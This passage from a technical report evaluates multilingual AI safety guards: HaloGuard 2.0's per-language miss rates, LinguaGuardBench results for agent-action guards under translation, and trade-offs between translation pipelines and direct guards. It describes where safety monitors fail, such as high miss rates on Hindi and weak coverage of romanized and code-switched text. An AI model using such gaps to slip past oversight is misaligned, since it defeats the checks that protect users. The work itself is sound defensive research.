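Checking the target model's answer can help when the input check misclassifies a prompt, because a harmful answer may be in clearer language than the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a guard that estimates after every token whether the answer so far is unsafe. The multilingual version has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained mainly on 1.06 million labeled answers in 17 languages. It stops an answer when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675.

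On a benchmark with the same 1,709 conversations in every language, its average F1 was 83.1, five points above the best earlier guard. The average hides large differences:

| Language | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Ten other European languages, average | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean, average | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% |
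| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% |

The guard officially supports Hindi, but it missed about 63 of 284 harmful answers in Hindi and 13 in English. It also flagged more harmless answers in Hindi than in English, so changing the threshold would reduce one type of error but increase the other. The scores may overstate the guard's performance, because Lenin and colleagues wrote additional training examples based on its errors on this benchmark.

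An early English version of the model had another weakness. It correctly handled only 13.9% of test pairs made up of a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt, because it was mostly judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. An output guard that does this would have the same trouble with an unfamiliar spelling as an input guard. Further training with matched answers reduced the problem, but the final model lost some of that improvement in exchange for better overall scores.

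Every training example for HaloGuard 2.0 is in a single language, so Lenin and colleagues warn that the guard only partly covers code-switched text. If the pharmacy's chatbot replies in the customer's mix of Hindi and English, the guard has to classify a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

### What translation does to guards for AI agents

Demirkiran and Ernstberger provide the most detailed evidence on how existing guards handle other languages. Their LinguaGuardBench contains 1,220 actions, 352 of them unsafe, that AI agents proposed in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The team translated only the 58 user requests behind these actions, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

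The evaluation covered 19 guards, including a control version of Gemini that never received the request. Tiny spacing changes alone, used as a placebo, altered 12.7% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts.

The table shows each guard's error rates with English requests and the largest change in any language tested, in percentage points:

| Guard | False positives, English | Largest change | Recall, English | Largest change |
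|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | +0.5 | 98.8% | −0.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.3% | −1.1 | 99.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35.0% | −1.0 | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +5.0 | 97.7% | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +2.8 | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +3.6 | 89.2% | −3.1 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −1.4 | 54.0% | −7.4 |

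The error rates of the frontier guards changed by about a point at most. Several open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless actions, with the largest increase for Nemotron 3.5 30B on Amharic requests. Only guards below 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. Nemotron Nano 9B lost 7.4 points on Amharic, but it already missed nearly half of the unsafe actions in English.

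A model's size only roughly predicts how much its verdicts change after translation. Qwen 3.8 27B's verdicts hardly changed, while the much smaller TS-Guard blocked more harmless actions in several languages. For ShieldAgent, a 7-billion-parameter guard built for agents, the share of harmless actions blocked fell by up to 7.6 points after translation. The four guards built for agents changed their verdicts more than general models of similar size.

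Rewording the requests in English had less effect. For general models, the share of verdicts it changed was at most 1.4 points higher than with the placebo, so the guards were reacting mainly to the language rather than the wording. However, a few requests account for most of the changes, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

The good results for frontier guards are weak evidence of how well they handle rare languages. The team tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 only in German, French and Turkish, and as noted earlier, Gemini's verdicts didn't depend on the request.

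The benchmark also tests only fully translated requests, not romanized or mixed ones. The requests are ordinary tasks, and the guards judge the agent's next action. The study therefore measures whether guards judge actions less accurately when the request is in another language, not whether they recognize a harmful request in that language.

### Choosing between the two approaches

None of these studies compares a normalization pipeline with a guard trained on every written form, using the same romanized or mixed prompts. The choice therefore depends mostly on practical differences:

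| | Normalization with an English guard | Guard trained on every form |
|---|---|---|
| Languages covered | Those the converter and translator handle well | Those in the training data, and to some extent related languages |
| Labeled data | English safety labels are enough | Labeled prompts in every form, though programs can make many of them |
| Delay | From a fraction of a second to several seconds for converted prompts | Usually tens of milliseconds for every prompt |
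| Upkeep | Test the whole chain whenever one part changes | Add examples and retrain when new spellings or threats appear |

A direct guard is the better choice for a service with a few languages and many users in each. The pharmacy's chatbot, for example, has to handle English, Hindi in Devanagari, romanized Hindi and mixtures of them. Its developers could convert a few thousand labeled Hindi prompts into the other forms, with several plausible romanized spellings for each word. They should test the guard on real customer messages, including harmless questions about medicines and overdoses.

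A direct guard also saves time because it doesn't have to wait for a translation. CREST's developers report that it is more than ten times as fast as large guards. But BanglaShield, another small model, reads at most 256 tokens at a time, so a service using it would have to divide long prompts and could miss harm that depends on several passages.

Translation makes more sense when a service receives occasional prompts in dozens of languages and has labeled data in only a few. For toxic comments, it usually beat classifiers trained on other data, but rarely beat those trained on matching data. It also helps when the service has its own safety rules and changes them often, because developers can update an English guard without preparing new examples in every language. But the translator has to handle the language well. If it doesn't, and labeled data is also missing, neither approach offers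 much protection.

A service can also use a direct guard for its main languages and translation for the rest. This keeps the delay low for most users, but which check a prompt gets then depends on the language identifier. A romanized prompt in a language the direct guard doesn't support could be sent to it by mistake, so developers should include such prompts in their tests.
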